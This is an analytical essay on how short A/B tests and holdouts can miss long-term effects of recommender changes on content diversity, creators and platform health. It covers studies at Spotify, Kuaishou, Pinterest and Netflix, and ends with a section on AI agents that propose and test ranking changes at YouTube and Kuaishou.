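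Launch reviewers who looked only at listening would have seen an excellent result. If they had also checked average entropy over all users, they would have seen a 21% gain in variety. They would have needed the separate analysis of listeners to find the narrowing, and a measure that compares people with each other to see that they had become less alike. Spotify gave the personalised row to everyone in late May 2019.

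Most of the effects shrank quickly after the test, when Spotify briefly removed the row and then gave both groups the same version in a less prominent place. The drop therefore does not show that the narrowing would be temporary if the system were permanent.

### Why field experiments disagree

Lee and Hosanagar (2019), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, studied "customers who bought this also bought" recommendations at a large North American retailer, with about 1.1 million users. Individual customers' purchases became more varied or stayed about the same, while the retailer's overall sales became less varied, much as in the four-viewer example.

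Holtz and colleagues suggest that the results differ partly because the retailer study measured sales of individual products, while theirs measured categories. But this can't be the whole explanation, since streams of individual podcasts also became less concentrated at Spotify. The difference in control groups may matter more. Spotify compared personalisation with lists of popular podcasts, which concentrate listening by design, whereas the retailer study measured the effect of introducing recommendations. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), personalisation also increased the variety of searches and sales across the platform at the furniture shop Wayfair, where the control group was shown popular items too.

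*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a more recent study of Netflix, estimates the effects of several alternative recommenders using a model that the researchers checked against an experiment. The current recommender led to much more varied viewing than a popularity-based one or an older personalisation method. Purely random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16% and add very little variety to what people watched, even though they would offer titles from the whole catalogue.

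*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated shoppers and music listeners using data from Amazon and the music site Last.fm. People who followed recommendations more often could end up with more varied consumption than people who followed them less, but at any fixed rate of following, each person's consumption became less varied over time. Because an A/B test compares its arms over the same period, it could show the first pattern and miss a decline that both arms share.

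### Tests of deliberately more varied recommendations

Chen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Diversity in Algorithmic Recommendations on Digital Content Consumption*, tested a recommender designed to show more diverse content on a large music-streaming platform. In a later summary, Chen (2025) reports that the recommender did not make the average user's consumption more diverse and slightly reduced the number of days on which people clicked. But for active users, who account for most of the platform's use, each 1% increase in the diversity of recommendations led to a 0.55% increase in the diversity of their consumption, with no change in total consumption. The platform also predicted these users' preferences more accurately, which may be why the extra variety suited them.

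For most users, the additional variety was in recommendations they ignored. A company that measures only what it shows people would still have counted this change as a success for everyone.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Full-stage Diversified Recommendation*, ran a series of tests on a short-video platform, with more than ten million users in total. They used two measures of video variety. *Concentration* is the number of videos in a short run minus the number of broad categories among them, so ten videos from three categories score 7. *Coverage* is the number of narrower categories, out of more than 300, that a person sees over the whole test. The table gives the results for three changes to the main ranking stage.

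| Change | Concentration (lower is more varied) | Coverage (higher is more varied) | Average time in app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour less familiar categories | −1.610% | +0.765% | −0.017% |
| Adjust for each category's usual appeal | −3.338% | +3.360% | +0.141% |
| Reward variety within a run of videos | −4.645% | −0.181% | +0.016% |

The second change divides a video's predicted score by the average for its category. Suppose a viewer has a 30% chance of watching most of a chess video and a 45% chance of watching most of a film clip. If the category averages are 20% and 45%, the adjusted scores are 1.5 and 1.0, so the chess video ranks higher. This favours videos that a person likes more than most people do over videos that almost everyone likes. The change increased time in the app and both measures of variety, but comments fell by 0.429%.

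The third change lowered both concentration, which suggests more diversity, and coverage, which suggests less. If someone sees ten football videos and then ten cooking videos, each run of ten has a concentration of 9. Mixing the same twenty videos together lowers the concentration of each run to 8, but coverage stays at two categories. The feed feels less repetitive without containing anything new. Whether this counts as more diversity depends on whether the company wants to prevent boredom or broaden people's viewing. Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results, so the small fall in coverage could be due to chance.

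### Kuaishou's ConAlign test

A recommender learns mostly from the videos it shows, so it may never learn that someone likes a category it has rarely shown them. *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou tried to correct this. The system occasionally inserts a video, picked at random from the full pool of candidates, at a random position in the feed. One part of the ranking model learns from ordinary viewing and another from people's reactions to the random videos. The second part makes the final predictions, but during training it also learns from the first wherever the first predicts better.

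Kuaishou tested the system on 10% of its users, after a seven-day A/A test.

| Metric | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Interest categories per viewer | +0.097% | 0.01% to 0.18% |
| Category concentration | −0.083% | −0.15% to −0.02% |
| Daily users | +0.069% | 0.01% to 0.13% |
| LT7 (retention) | +0.029% | 0.005% to 0.055% |
| Effective plays | +0.184% | 0.03% to 0.33% |
| Watch time | +0.075% | −0.06% to 0.20% |

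An interest category counts if the viewer has given enough positive feedback on it over seven days. Concentration is higher when a session's videos cover fewer categories.

The improvement in variety is statistically significant but tiny. If viewers had 20 interest categories on average, a rise of 0.097% would mean one more category for about one person in fifty. Across the interval, that could range from one in 500 to one in 28. Such a small average change could also come from a large change for a few people, but nothing in the table shows that this happened.

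More viewing is also a simpler explanation for part of the gain. Effective plays rose by 0.184%, and people who watch more will reach the feedback threshold in more categories even if their tastes and feeds stay the same. The fall in concentration is better evidence that the feed became more varied, because concentration measures the mix of videos within a session.

The test is most useful as evidence that a system can increase variety without reducing retention or watch time. Variety and retention both rose slightly, and watch time showed no significant loss. But the test does not show that the added variety caused more people to return, since the new system also predicted people's interests differently. Zhang and colleagues motivate the project with data showing that viewers with more interest categories have better retention. That correlation would exist even if variety had no effect,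 because frequent users have more opportunities to give feedback.

Both diversity metrics concern individual viewers, so the results leave open whether viewers became more alike or whether fewer creators shared the audience.

### How the category scheme affects the result

Every measure of variety depends on how the platform categorizes content. Li and colleagues used three levels of labels, so a drumming video might be labeled "Music", "Musical instrument" and "Drum kit". Suppose someone divides their viewing time equally between videos about drums, guitars, pianos and violins. Their viewing has an entropy of 0 bits at the two broader levels and 2 bits at the narrowest. Replacing the violin videos with cooking videos would increase entropy at the broader levels but leave it at 2 bits at the narrowest.

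The Spotify experiment used 13 category labels, which podcasters chose for their own shows. If a show had several labels, the researchers divided each stream equally among them. Someone who listened only to *World's Best Parents*, which had four labels, therefore had an entropy equivalent to 2 bits, while someone who listened to five shows labelled only "Comedy" had 0. Holtz and colleagues could not tell how much of the measured narrowing came from people choosing shows with fewer labels.

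One improvement is to take into account how unlike the categories are. *Understanding Musical Diversity via Online Social Media* (2016) does this for Last.fm users with *Rao–Stirling diversity*:

diversity = sum over pairs of categories of (first share × second share × distance between them).

Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 1, the distance from football to basketball is 0.2 and from football to opera is 0.9. A viewer who splits their time evenly between football and basketball scores 0.10, counting the pair in both directions, and one who splits it evenly between football and opera scores 0.45. Shannon entropy would be 1 bit for both viewers.

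The Last.fm study calculated the distances between genres from listening data, treating two genres as close if the same people listened to both. If a platform updated its distances this way, a recommender that regularly showed opera to football fans would make the two categories look more similar. Measured diversity could then fall even though people's viewing had not changed since the last measurement.

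### When diversity becomes a target

Goodhart's law applies to diversity metrics as much as to watch time. If a company rewards a higher number of interest categories per viewer, the recommender can show each person just enough of a new category to pass the threshold. If that threshold is three positive reactions, someone who watches and likes 97 football videos and three cooking videos counts as having two interests, the same as someone who watches and likes 50 of each, although the entropy of the first person's viewing is 0.19 bits and that of the second is 1 bit.

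Rewarding entropy prevents that trick but allows others. The platform could give everyone the same second genre, as in the four-viewer example, or alternate between categories whether or not people want to watch them. Podcasters could add labels to their shows. At the time of the Spotify test, inaccurate labels could get a show removed from important places such as the iTunes store, which discouraged false labeling. But if broad labels brought more recommendations, podcasters would have a reason to exaggerate what their shows cover.

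Using diversity as a guardrail is safer, because the company then has no reason to keep increasing it. The four-viewer change would still pass a guardrail on variety per viewer, so the company would also need one on platform-wide variety. It should measure the variety of what people watch as well as what the recommender shows them, since showing people unwanted videos can easily increase the variety shown without changing what they watch.

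### Whether more variety is better

Some people value variety for its effects on society, whether or not viewers ask for it. This argument is strongest for news, because what one person learns affects how they vote and what they tell others. In an experiment at a German news outlet, Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2020) found that personalised recommendations reduced the diversity of what people read compared with an editor's choices. Another version of the paper, *The Editor and the Algorithm*, points out that a news site may ignore these wider effects when it optimises for its own readers. Genre metrics are poor evidence of this kind of variety, because someone can watch sport, cooking and politics and still hear only one political view.

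On the alternative view, variety is good only when viewers want it. A person who uses an app solely to learn chess loses nothing by having an entropy of zero. In Chen's experiment, the average music listener used the platform slightly less when it offered more diverse content. Li and colleagues found that people watched less when a run of videos was very repetitive, but sometimes also when it was extremely varied. *WatchLens* (2026) studied 30 students, who returned to the main feed more often when the suggestions next to a video came from all categories instead of the same one, but did not leave the platform noticeably more often.

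However, what people watch is an imperfect guide to what they want. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign in which a short-video platform promoted clips of celebrities telling people to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and overall engagement remained higher for weeks afterwards. Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content, so it had little evidence that they liked it until the campaign. A narrow feed may therefore reflect what the system has tried more than what the viewer prefers. Discovering a hidden preference does not necessarily help the viewer, though, and in this case it came with more late-night use.

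Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, found that people with more diverse listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. This correlation does not show whether variety keeps people on the service, because people who love music may both explore more and stay longer.

Variety can also help the supply of content, because a platform whose audience has a wide range of interests can support more kinds of creators. This benefit depends on variety across the platform and hardly at all on variety per viewer. Before the change in the four-viewer example, every viewer has an entropy of zero, yet all four genres have an audience. Supporting supply may leave viewers worse off in the short term. For example, viewing time rose after a platform hid half of small creators' videos. Hu and colleagues nevertheless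 regard small creators as a source of diverse content and fresh perspectives.

Someone's view of the four-viewer change therefore depends on why they value variety. If the viewers enjoy both pop and news, the change is good for them. A person concerned about public life might be glad that everyone now watches some news, or worry that they all watch the same news. The change badly hurts the football and cooking creators.

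## Effects that appear only after the test

In the four-viewer example, the football and cooking creators lose their audience on the day of the launch. But they might keep posting for months before giving up, and a viewer who misses football might take just as long to switch to another app. A two-week test could record the lost views but would end before anyone left.

*Platform health* means the platform's ability to keep its viewers, creators and stock of content over time. Because it depends on the future, a company can't measure it directly and has to predict it from current indicators, such as daily users or active creators. Two apps can each have a million active creators, but the one whose creators all plan to stay is much healthier than the one where half are about to quit.

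### How much a short test misses

A test of one to three weeks is a poor basis for this prediction because people react slowly. Creators need time to notice that their audience has changed and to make something different. At Kwai, the number of people uploading rose gradually over 21 days. Viewers also take time to leave. In an experiment published in 2013, Bing deliberately gave some people worse search results. They put more effort into searching and only gradually came back less often. The recommender also retrains on what people watched because of the change, so a year later it differs somewhat from the system the company tested.

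Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, a ranking change takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the rest of the effect continues to halve every month, then

share of the effect visible after t days = 1 − 0.5^(t/30).

This gives 15% of the eventual effect after one week, 38% after three weeks and 88% after three months. A change that eventually reduces the platform's daily users by 0.5% would reduce them by only about 0.07% after a week, too little to distinguish from zero in many tests.

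A short test usually gets the direction of the long-term effect right, though. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The workshop participants considered reversals rare, and thought that publications exaggerate how common they are because reversals make better stories. The known exceptions often involve content quality.

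| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality terms from the ranking for a random group (2019 document) | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| Facebook sends only the most relevant notifications (2022 report) | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube ranks "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout's after three months |

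*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) adds an older example. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but more viewers returned in the long term. In all four cases, the version that did better in the long run looked worse at the start.

The 95% agreement at Netflix is reassuring about viewers, at least over two months. It is weak evidence about creators, because viewers in both arms choose from the same catalogue however long the test runs. The evidence on long-term effects also comes from an unusual set of experiments. As Sigerson and colleagues point out, companies tend to stop a test early if the result is dramatic, and they reserve long holdouts for their most important changes.

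### Adaptation bias

Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe a related problem at Roblox, a platform where users play games that other users have made. A full launch changes what creators make, which items become popular and what data the recommender learns from. A small test measures the new system before any of this has happened, on a platform that is still adapted to the old one. They define the resulting error as

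adaptation bias = effect in the test − full-launch effect,

where the full-launch effect includes everyone's adaptation to the new system. The bias has two parts:

adaptation bias = (new system's result in the test − its result after a full launch) − (old system's result in the test − its result when everyone has it).

If only 5% of viewers are in the treatment arm, the platform barely changes, so the second bracket is close to zero, though the first can be large. In the invented example below, the same test result precedes two very different outcomes.

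| Minutes per viewer per day | Creators adapt to the new system | Creators leave |
|---|---|---|
| Old system for everyone | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Control arm | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Treatment arm | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| New system for everyone | 61.2 | 59.4 |
| Effect in the test | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Full-launch effect | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| Adaptation bias | −0.9 | +0.9 |

Zheng and Zhao are mainly concerned with tests that hide a benefit. For example, a multiplayer game may need more players than a small treatment group can supply. Creators also have little reason to change their style for a ranking system that few users see, and payments may still reward what worked under the old one.

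Zheng and Zhao give two cases from practice. In the first, the company redesigned the thumbnails in its recommendation feed and launched the new format in two phases, each for different groups of users. Both times, the A/B test before launch found no significant effect, but analyses after launch found an improvement. Zheng and Zhao suggest that creators had updated their thumbnails to suit the new format, and that items which looked good in it then gained exposure. In the second case, changes to the ranking formula and model training had small positive effects in tests and consistently larger ones after launch.

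This evidence is only suggestive, because Zheng and Zhao report just the direction of the effects and do not explain how they measured them after launch. The second phase of the thumbnail launch is also a little puzzling, because the second test should have detected some of the benefit if creators had already updated their thumbnails after the first phase. Still, the ranking changes looked better after launch than in their tests, and chance alone would normally have the opposite effect, because companies favour changes with lucky test results.

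A short test can also miss the benefit of a change that protects creators. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) gives an example with three creators who may leave if too few people see their work. One has broad appeal, one makes niche content that a particular group of viewers values highly, and one makes poor content that no group prefers. Guaranteeing every creator some exposure keeps the niche creator on the platform, but it also forces the system to recommend the poor content, which immediately makes viewers less satisfied. A short test would measure this drop in satisfaction but end before the niche creator would have left without the guarantee.

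Zheng and Zhao recommend expanding the treatment arm to half of all users before launch and checking whether the effect grows. If it rises from +0.3 to +0.7 minutes, the company can expect a larger gain from a full launch. But this check is much better at finding hidden benefits than hidden harm. When a creator leaves, viewers in both arms lose that creator, so the measured effect could stay at +0.3 no matter how many users are in treatment.

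### How departures can make a harmful change look good

A change can also raise the number of users for months and then lower it permanently. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, shows this with a simple model. New users join in every period, and at the end of each period

chance that a user leaves = (1 − q) × (1 − e),

where q is the quality of the user's recommendations and e is a loyalty that the recommender can't observe. Both are between 0 and 1. Users who leave never return.

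In Ma's main example, the recommender serves some users well (q = 0.75) and others badly (q = 0.25). Each group contains equal numbers of loyal newcomers (e = 0.75) and less loyal ones (e = 0.25). If 100 people join each period, 25 of each of the four types, the platform settles at 711 users. Most of them are well served, because well-served users stay longest.

The company then tests an algorithm that raises quality for the badly served group from 0.25 to 0.44 and lowers it for the well-served group from 0.75 to 0.70.

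| | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Users who leave in the first period | 14.1% | 13.6% |
| Average quality in the first period | 0.625 | 0.637 |
| Users after two periods | 711 | 715 |
| Users in the long run | 711 | 686 |
| Average quality in the long run | 0.625 | 0.611 |

A one-period test shows better recommendations and fewer users leaving. The number of users rises for two periods and stays above its original level until the seventh. It eventually settles 3.5% below that level. If a period is a month, as it might be for a subscription service, even a six-month test would show a gain.

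The benefit appears quickly because badly served users come and go quickly, so their number soon rises from 178 towards 237. The loss takes longer to appear because it falls on people who would have stayed for a long time. Under the old algorithm, a loyal, well-served user has a 6.25% chance of leaving in each period and stays for 16 periods on average. The new algorithm raises that chance to 7.4% and shortens the average stay to 13.5 periods. This adds only about one departure per hundred such users in any one period, but the well-served group eventually shrinks from 533 people to 449.

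Ma's result is theoretical, and it requires the proportional improvement for badly served users to be more than nine times the proportional loss for the others. In the example, it is twelve times. A company could detect the problem early by looking at the two groups separately, because the well-served group's departure rate rises by 19% in the first period. In this model, dividing each group's size by the factor by which its departure rate changes gives the correct long-run sizes.

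The model contains no creators, but the same arithmetic would apply to them. Suppose a change greatly helps newcomers, most of whom soon quit, and slightly hurts established creators who would have stayed for years. The number of active creators could rise for months before it fell below its original level. A company would need to track departures by length of career to predict this decline.

### The sleep-reminder campaign

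A recommender also learns from what viewers do during an experiment, which can change what it recommends later. This may be why the celebrity sleep reminders that Luo and colleagues studied backfired. The reminders were clips by 28 celebrities, mostly under 30 seconds long, shown on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost stopped once a user had received one clip. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group.

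During the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Total use remained 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks after the campaign, then returned to normal. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

These averages include many people who never saw a clip, since only 18.5% of the treatment group and 2.3% of the control group received one. If the clips caused the whole difference, they raised late-night use by about 93% among people who saw one because of the boost. That is a very large effect for half a minute of video, so Luo and colleagues looked for a cause beyond the clips.

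Luo and colleagues propose that the clips retrained the recommender. Before the campaign, it had shown some people too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them. They call this an "inaction zone", because ordinary viewing never provides strong enough evidence to change the recommendations. These viewers' responses to the clips gave the system new information about their tastes, and it continued to recommend different videos after the boost ended.

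Several findings support this explanation. Recommendations shifted across many of the platform's 38 content categories, and the categories that gained most tended to be ones celebrity fans already watched. People also became more likely to watch the videos they were shown, but this increase was not significantly related to how close a category was to celebrity content. If the clips had simply advertised celebrities, one would expect the increase to follow the same pattern as the recommendations. Time spent on live streams, which the short-video recommender does not select, hardly changed.

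But nobody observed the retraining directly, and some results don't fit that explanation well. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos in people's recommendations rose by 3.9%, while the share of celebrity entertainment, the category the clips belonged to, rose by only 0.6%. People who stay up later may also watch different things at 2 a.m., which could change the mix of recommendations even if the recommender had learned nothing about celebrities. Luo and colleagues expected the largest shift towards celebrity content among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of it. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

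The platform could have detected the increase in late-night use within a week, but not how long it would last or how it would affect other creators. Treatment users received 1.5% fewer recommendations of car videos during the campaign and 2.5% fewer over the following eight weeks. The true effect on recommendations may be larger, because the control group's recommender learned from the same pool of data. Treatment users still watched about as many car videos, but makers of videos about rural life had slightly fewer plays. Neither group of creators was involved in the campaign.

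### Google's test of a smaller catalogue

If a change affects the supply of content, a company also needs to know how much that supply matters to viewers. Su and colleagues, whose reserved slots greatly increased the number of successful videos, tried to measure this by hiding a random x% of videos from each viewer in the treatment arms for four weeks. The hidden videos differed between viewers but stayed the same for each viewer. The system retrieved extra candidates to compensate, so the ranking model had as many videos to rank as before. Each arm had 5% of traffic.

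The outcome was *satisfied daily active users*, the number of people per day who have a satisfying interaction with the platform, as predicted from satisfaction surveys. This number fell significantly at every size of reduction tested, and the loss grew over the four weeks, so a one-week test would have underestimated it. The loss was roughly proportional to the fall in the number of videos that could find an audience.

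Su and colleagues combine this result with their earlier one to argue that exploration should make viewers more satisfied in the long run, since it increases the number of successful videos and viewers are less satisfied when there are fewer successful videos. They add that the relationship may be proportional only within a certain range, and that the benefit could level off once the catalogue is large enough.

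The argument also assumes that adding videos helps viewers as much as removing them hurts. Hiding videos at random takes away some of a viewer's established favourites, whereas exploration adds videos that nobody yet knew were good. A viewer might badly miss a tenth of the catalogue if it were hidden, but hardly notice if the catalogue grew by a tenth.

Su and colleagues tested the effect on viewers more directly with their subtler exploration method, the one based on the ranking model's uncertainty. In a six-week viewer-split test, the gain in satisfied daily users grew over time. This shows that exploration can benefit viewers, but the benefit can't have come from a larger catalogue, since both arms had the same one. Su and colleagues suggest that people discovered new interests or simply liked newer videos. Their experiments support each step from exploration to a larger catalogue to satisfied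 viewers, but no single experiment tests the whole sequence.

The catalogue test also had almost no effect on creators. A video missing for one viewer was still available to most others, so creators had no reason to post less. The test estimates what viewers lose when content disappears, but a company would still have to find out separately whether a launch causes content to disappear.

### Pinterest's three measurements

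Pinterest links a slow measurement of new content's value to a metric it can use in ordinary tests. Gudmundsson and colleagues describe three levels.

1. *The fresh-content holdout* runs for a long time. People in the holdout see only content that existed before the experiment began, while everyone else also gets new content. To keep the comparison fair, Pinterest removes an equal amount of content at random from the second group's catalogue.
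2. *The graduation count* is the number of new posts that collect a set number of positive engagements within a set period, such as 28 days. By then, Pinterest can predict fairly well how much people will like the post.
3. *The fast metric* is the one Pinterest uses in its viewer-split tests, positive engagement with under-explored posts (those that have neither graduated nor proved unpopular).

In principle, when under-explored posts get more engagement, more of them graduate, so viewers see better new content and come back. Pinterest has been making changes based on this reasoning since 2024.

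| Outcome | Change | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Extra successful sessions due to new content, North America | +24% | 2025 with 2024 |
| The same, other countries | +49% | 2025 with 2024 |
| Extra shopping sessions due to new content, North America | +63% | 2025 with 2024 |
| The same, other countries | +29% | 2025 with 2024 |
| Posts that graduated within 28 days | +41% | 2025 with 2024 |
| Engagement with under-explored posts, home feed | +37% | Launched system with holdout |
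| The same, search | +13% | Launched system with holdout |
| The same, recommendations next to posts | +27% | Launched system with holdout |
| Successful content providers | +99% | 2025 with 2024 |

The first four rows show how much the gain from new content grew, not how much sessions grew. If new content added 2.8% to sessions in one year and 3.5% in the next, the table would show about +24%. New content matters most for shopping. In the 2025 holdout, it increased shopping sessions by 18.5%, more than five times its effect on other sessions in North America.

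Only the three figures for under-explored posts compare people with and without the new systems over the same period. The other figures compare one year with the next, so other changes could have contributed, such as more merchants uploading their products or better photographs. All three levels improved over the same year, as Pinterest's theory predicts, but this is weak evidence that one improvement caused the next.

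The holdouts also give a reason not to add up the results of individual tests. For the recommendations next to posts, Gudmundsson and colleagues list eight groups of launches that each raised engagement with under-explored posts by 3% to 19%. These gains add up to about 64%, but the holdout shows a gain of only 27%. Some of the launches probably came before the holdout. Others may have had test results inflated by chance, or promoted the same posts as an earlier change. The holdout group may also have benefited from the changes, because the old system can recommend good posts once the new one has discovered them.

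Pinterest's evidence on diversity is a 99% increase in the number of successful content providers, meaning individuals or merchants whose content receives more than a certain share of all engagement on the site. Because the threshold is a share, growth in Pinterest's total traffic can't explain the increase.

However, the count does not show which providers lost share. Suppose a provider needs 1% of engagement to count as successful, and one provider has 50%, ten have 1% each and eighty have 0.5% each. Then ten of the eighty double their share to 1%, and another ten lose everything. The number of successful providers rises from 11 to 21, an increase of 91%, while the number with any audience falls from 91 to 81. The largest provider still has half of all engagement. To rule out such a case, Pinterest would have to report the whole distribution, or at least the top-1% share and the number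 of providers with any engagement. Even then, a comparison between years could not show how much of the change the recommender caused.

### Whether the fast metric would survive as a target

Pinterest's engineers already use the fast metric to choose what to launch, so it is subject to Goodhart's law, like any other proxy. A participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe gave an example. A company finds in its past experiments that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60. A team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, which raises day-7 engagement but not day-60 engagement.

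Pinterest's metric counts positive engagement instead of impressions, so showing people more new posts is not enough to raise it. Every experiment also had a strict guardrail on overall engagement. But the metric does not depend on whether any post graduates. If a post graduates after 50 positive engagements, a system could collect 1,000 engagements as 50 on each of 20 posts or 40 on each of 25 posts. The fast metric would be the same, but 20 posts would graduate in the first case and none in the second.

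The graduation count would reveal this problem, but it has its own weaknesses. A merchant could delete a popular product and upload it again, and the system would treat it as a new post with an excellent chance of graduating. Engineers could also choose to explore posts that almost everyone likes a little, such as pictures of cakes. Both would improve the fast metric and the graduation count while giving viewers little they didn't already have.

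The fresh-content holdout is less likely to mislead, because it measures whether new content brings people back for successful sessions. If the two faster metrics kept rising while the holdout's gain stayed flat, Pinterest would know that something had gone wrong, but not which of its many launches was responsible, and it might take a year to find out. The fast metric can therefore remain a useful target only if Pinterest keeps comparing it with the slower measurements and replaces it when they no longer agree.

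None of the three measures whether creators are better off. A post can graduate without its creator earning anything or deciding to make another.

### What a holdout cannot show

A holdout is still the best common method for measuring the combined effect of many launches on viewers. It can also show whether their effects on diversity accumulate. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* reports a 60-day experiment at Netflix, run from February to April 2025 with about 8.6 million members. The experiment compared members who received every improvement to the recommender with a holdout that received none. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37% and shifted plays from the most popular 5% of titles towards the next 45%, with little change for the bottom half.

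The study measured concentration with the *Herfindahl–Hirschman index*, the sum of every title's squared share. The index is 1 if everyone watches the same title and 0.5 if two titles split the audience equally. It fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays, so successive launches at Netflix made viewing slightly less concentrated, the opposite of the accumulating loss in the fourth premise. But the launches did little for the least popular titles, and Netflix chooses its own catalogue, so the result is limited evidence about platforms where anyone can upload.

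The main weakness of a holdout on such platforms is that its viewers share creators with everyone else. Suppose viewers spend 60 minutes a day on an app. Over a year, the company launches a series of changes that would raise viewing by 3% if the catalogue stayed the same. But the changes also drive away many small creators, and the poorer catalogue reduces everyone's viewing by 5%.

| | Minutes per day |
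|---|---|
| All viewers a year ago | 60.0 |
| Holdout today | 57.0 |
| Everyone else today | 58.7 |

The launches reduced viewing by about 2%, but the company compares the last two rows and concludes that they increased it by 3%. The comparison doesn't show the decline because the holdout lost the same creators as everyone else. Running the holdout for another year would not help. The company could compare today's figures with last year's, but then it couldn't easily separate the effect of its launches from that of a new competitor or a change in fashion. A holdout also hides benefits, because if better recommendations attract good creators, viewers in the holdout can watch those creators too.

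Pinterest's fresh-content holdout keeps new posts from a group of users, which shows roughly what viewers would lose if creators stopped posting. It can't show whether a change to the recommender would make creators stop, because they still reach nearly everyone else.

Long experiments also have smaller problems. Sigerson and colleagues note that the launched system keeps changing during a long holdout, so the result reflects the whole sequence of changes and is hard to attribute to any one of them. As new users join the platform, the people in the experiment may also become less representative of its users.

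To measure creators' responses over a year, a company could keep an entire country on the old system, ideally one where people mostly watch local creators, so that launches elsewhere would hardly affect those creators' audience. A test with so few countries would be imprecise, and everyone in that country would go a year without the changes, including any that were good for viewers and creators.

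## When AI agents propose and select the changes

Measuring how creators respond to a launch can take months, but producing new launches is getting much faster. In 2026, several platforms described AI agents that do much of the work of producing launches. These agents are language models with tools that let them write code, start tests, read the results and decide what to try next. Engineers still make some decisions, but they mostly choose from options the agents have already selected.

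### YouTube's two loops

Wang and colleagues' *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* describes a YouTube system that divides the work between two agents, both based on Google's Gemini models. The agents share a journal that lists every configuration tried so far, its score on recorded data, and any live results.

1. An engineer gives the system a research idea.
2. The *offline agent*, or fast loop, wakes every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs and score the results on recorded data. Viewers see none of this.
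3. The *online agent*, or slow loop, runs once a day. It ranks the candidates in the journal, puts the best ones into live A/B tests and stops tests that no longer look promising.
4. The online agent adds the live results to the journal, and both agents use them to choose what to try next.
5. An engineer reviews the final metrics.

The offline agent has three roles. Two change the ranking model's training procedure and internal structure, and are scored on the model's prediction error on recorded data. The third rewrites the reward. It searches viewing logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer, and bases new rewards on them. It can't use prediction error to compare rewards, because a model that only has to predict clicks will make smaller errors than one that also has to predict satisfaction. Instead, it checks how well the retrained model's predictions match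 a proxy metric, such as how often people watch for a long time.

Changing the reward can affect creators more than improving the training procedure can, because it changes what the recommender is optimized for. In one successful change, the agent multiplied the existing reward by a new signal for whether the viewer is actively engaging with content on the site. A reward like this might reduce recommendations of music or rain sounds that people play in the background, which would hurt their creators. Wang and colleagues do not report which creators gained or lost.

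### Small gains from many more experiments

Most of the gains for YouTube as a whole were a few hundredths of a percent. The table shows the five largest. The second column of results is for the part of YouTube where the agents made the change.

| Change | YouTube-level metric | Local metric |
|---|---|---|
| New training algorithm | +0.06% | +0.12% |
| New network structure | +0.06% | +0.14% |
| New signal in the reward | +0.05% | +0.17% |
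| Adjusted reward settings | +0.05% | +0.21% |
| New network structure, elsewhere on YouTube | +0.08% | +1.10% |

Wang and colleagues list nine changes, of which six significantly raised the YouTube-level metric and eight significantly raised the local metric. On the main surface, the agents' changes did better on average than 64% of engineers' manual launches from the previous six months by the YouTube-level metric, and better than 73% by the local metric.

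Engineers had run roughly one to ten experiments a week, while the agents run about 100. The language models cost about $20,000 over six months. For one task, engineers had spent several months adjusting four settings of the reward without finding values that improved both metrics. The same task took the agent two weeks. It had no offline score for this task, so it selected the settings entirely by their live results.

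The results tables contain only these two metrics, which the paper does not name, and give no separate figures for uploads, new creators' views or diversity. The engineers may still have checked these. The online agent's instructions include guardrails, such as not letting a third metric rise by more than 1%, and the engineers may well review metrics that the paper leaves out. But the system's stated goal is to maximise its north star metrics within limits such as training cost, so any protection for creators has to come from the choice of those metrics, the guardrails or the final review. If the same number of engineers review ten times as many experiments, they have a tenth of the time for each final review.

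### How Kuaishou's A/B Agent scores a change

Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, publish the formula that an agent at Kuaishou uses to compare test results. The agent works on shopping recommendations in short-video feeds. It searches records of past experiments for ideas, proposes a change, tests it on 10% of traffic and uses the results to propose the next one. The score of a tested change is

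utility = sum over core metrics of (weight × change) − λ × sum over guardrails of (weight × loss),

where the loss is the size of any fall in a guardrail metric, or zero if the metric rose, and λ determines how much guardrail losses count.

Suppose that sales are the only core metric, watch time is the only guardrail, both have a weight of 1, and λ is 5.

| | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | +4.0% | +4.1% |
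| Watch time | −0.2% | −0.2% |
| New sellers' sales | 0% | −40% |
| Utility | 3.0 | 3.1 |

The agent prefers change B. Neither sum includes new sellers' sales, so their weight is zero, and the agent would still prefer B if those sales fell by 90%. If the company added them as a guardrail with a weight of only 0.01, the same fall would reduce B's utility to 1.1, and the agent would prefer A.

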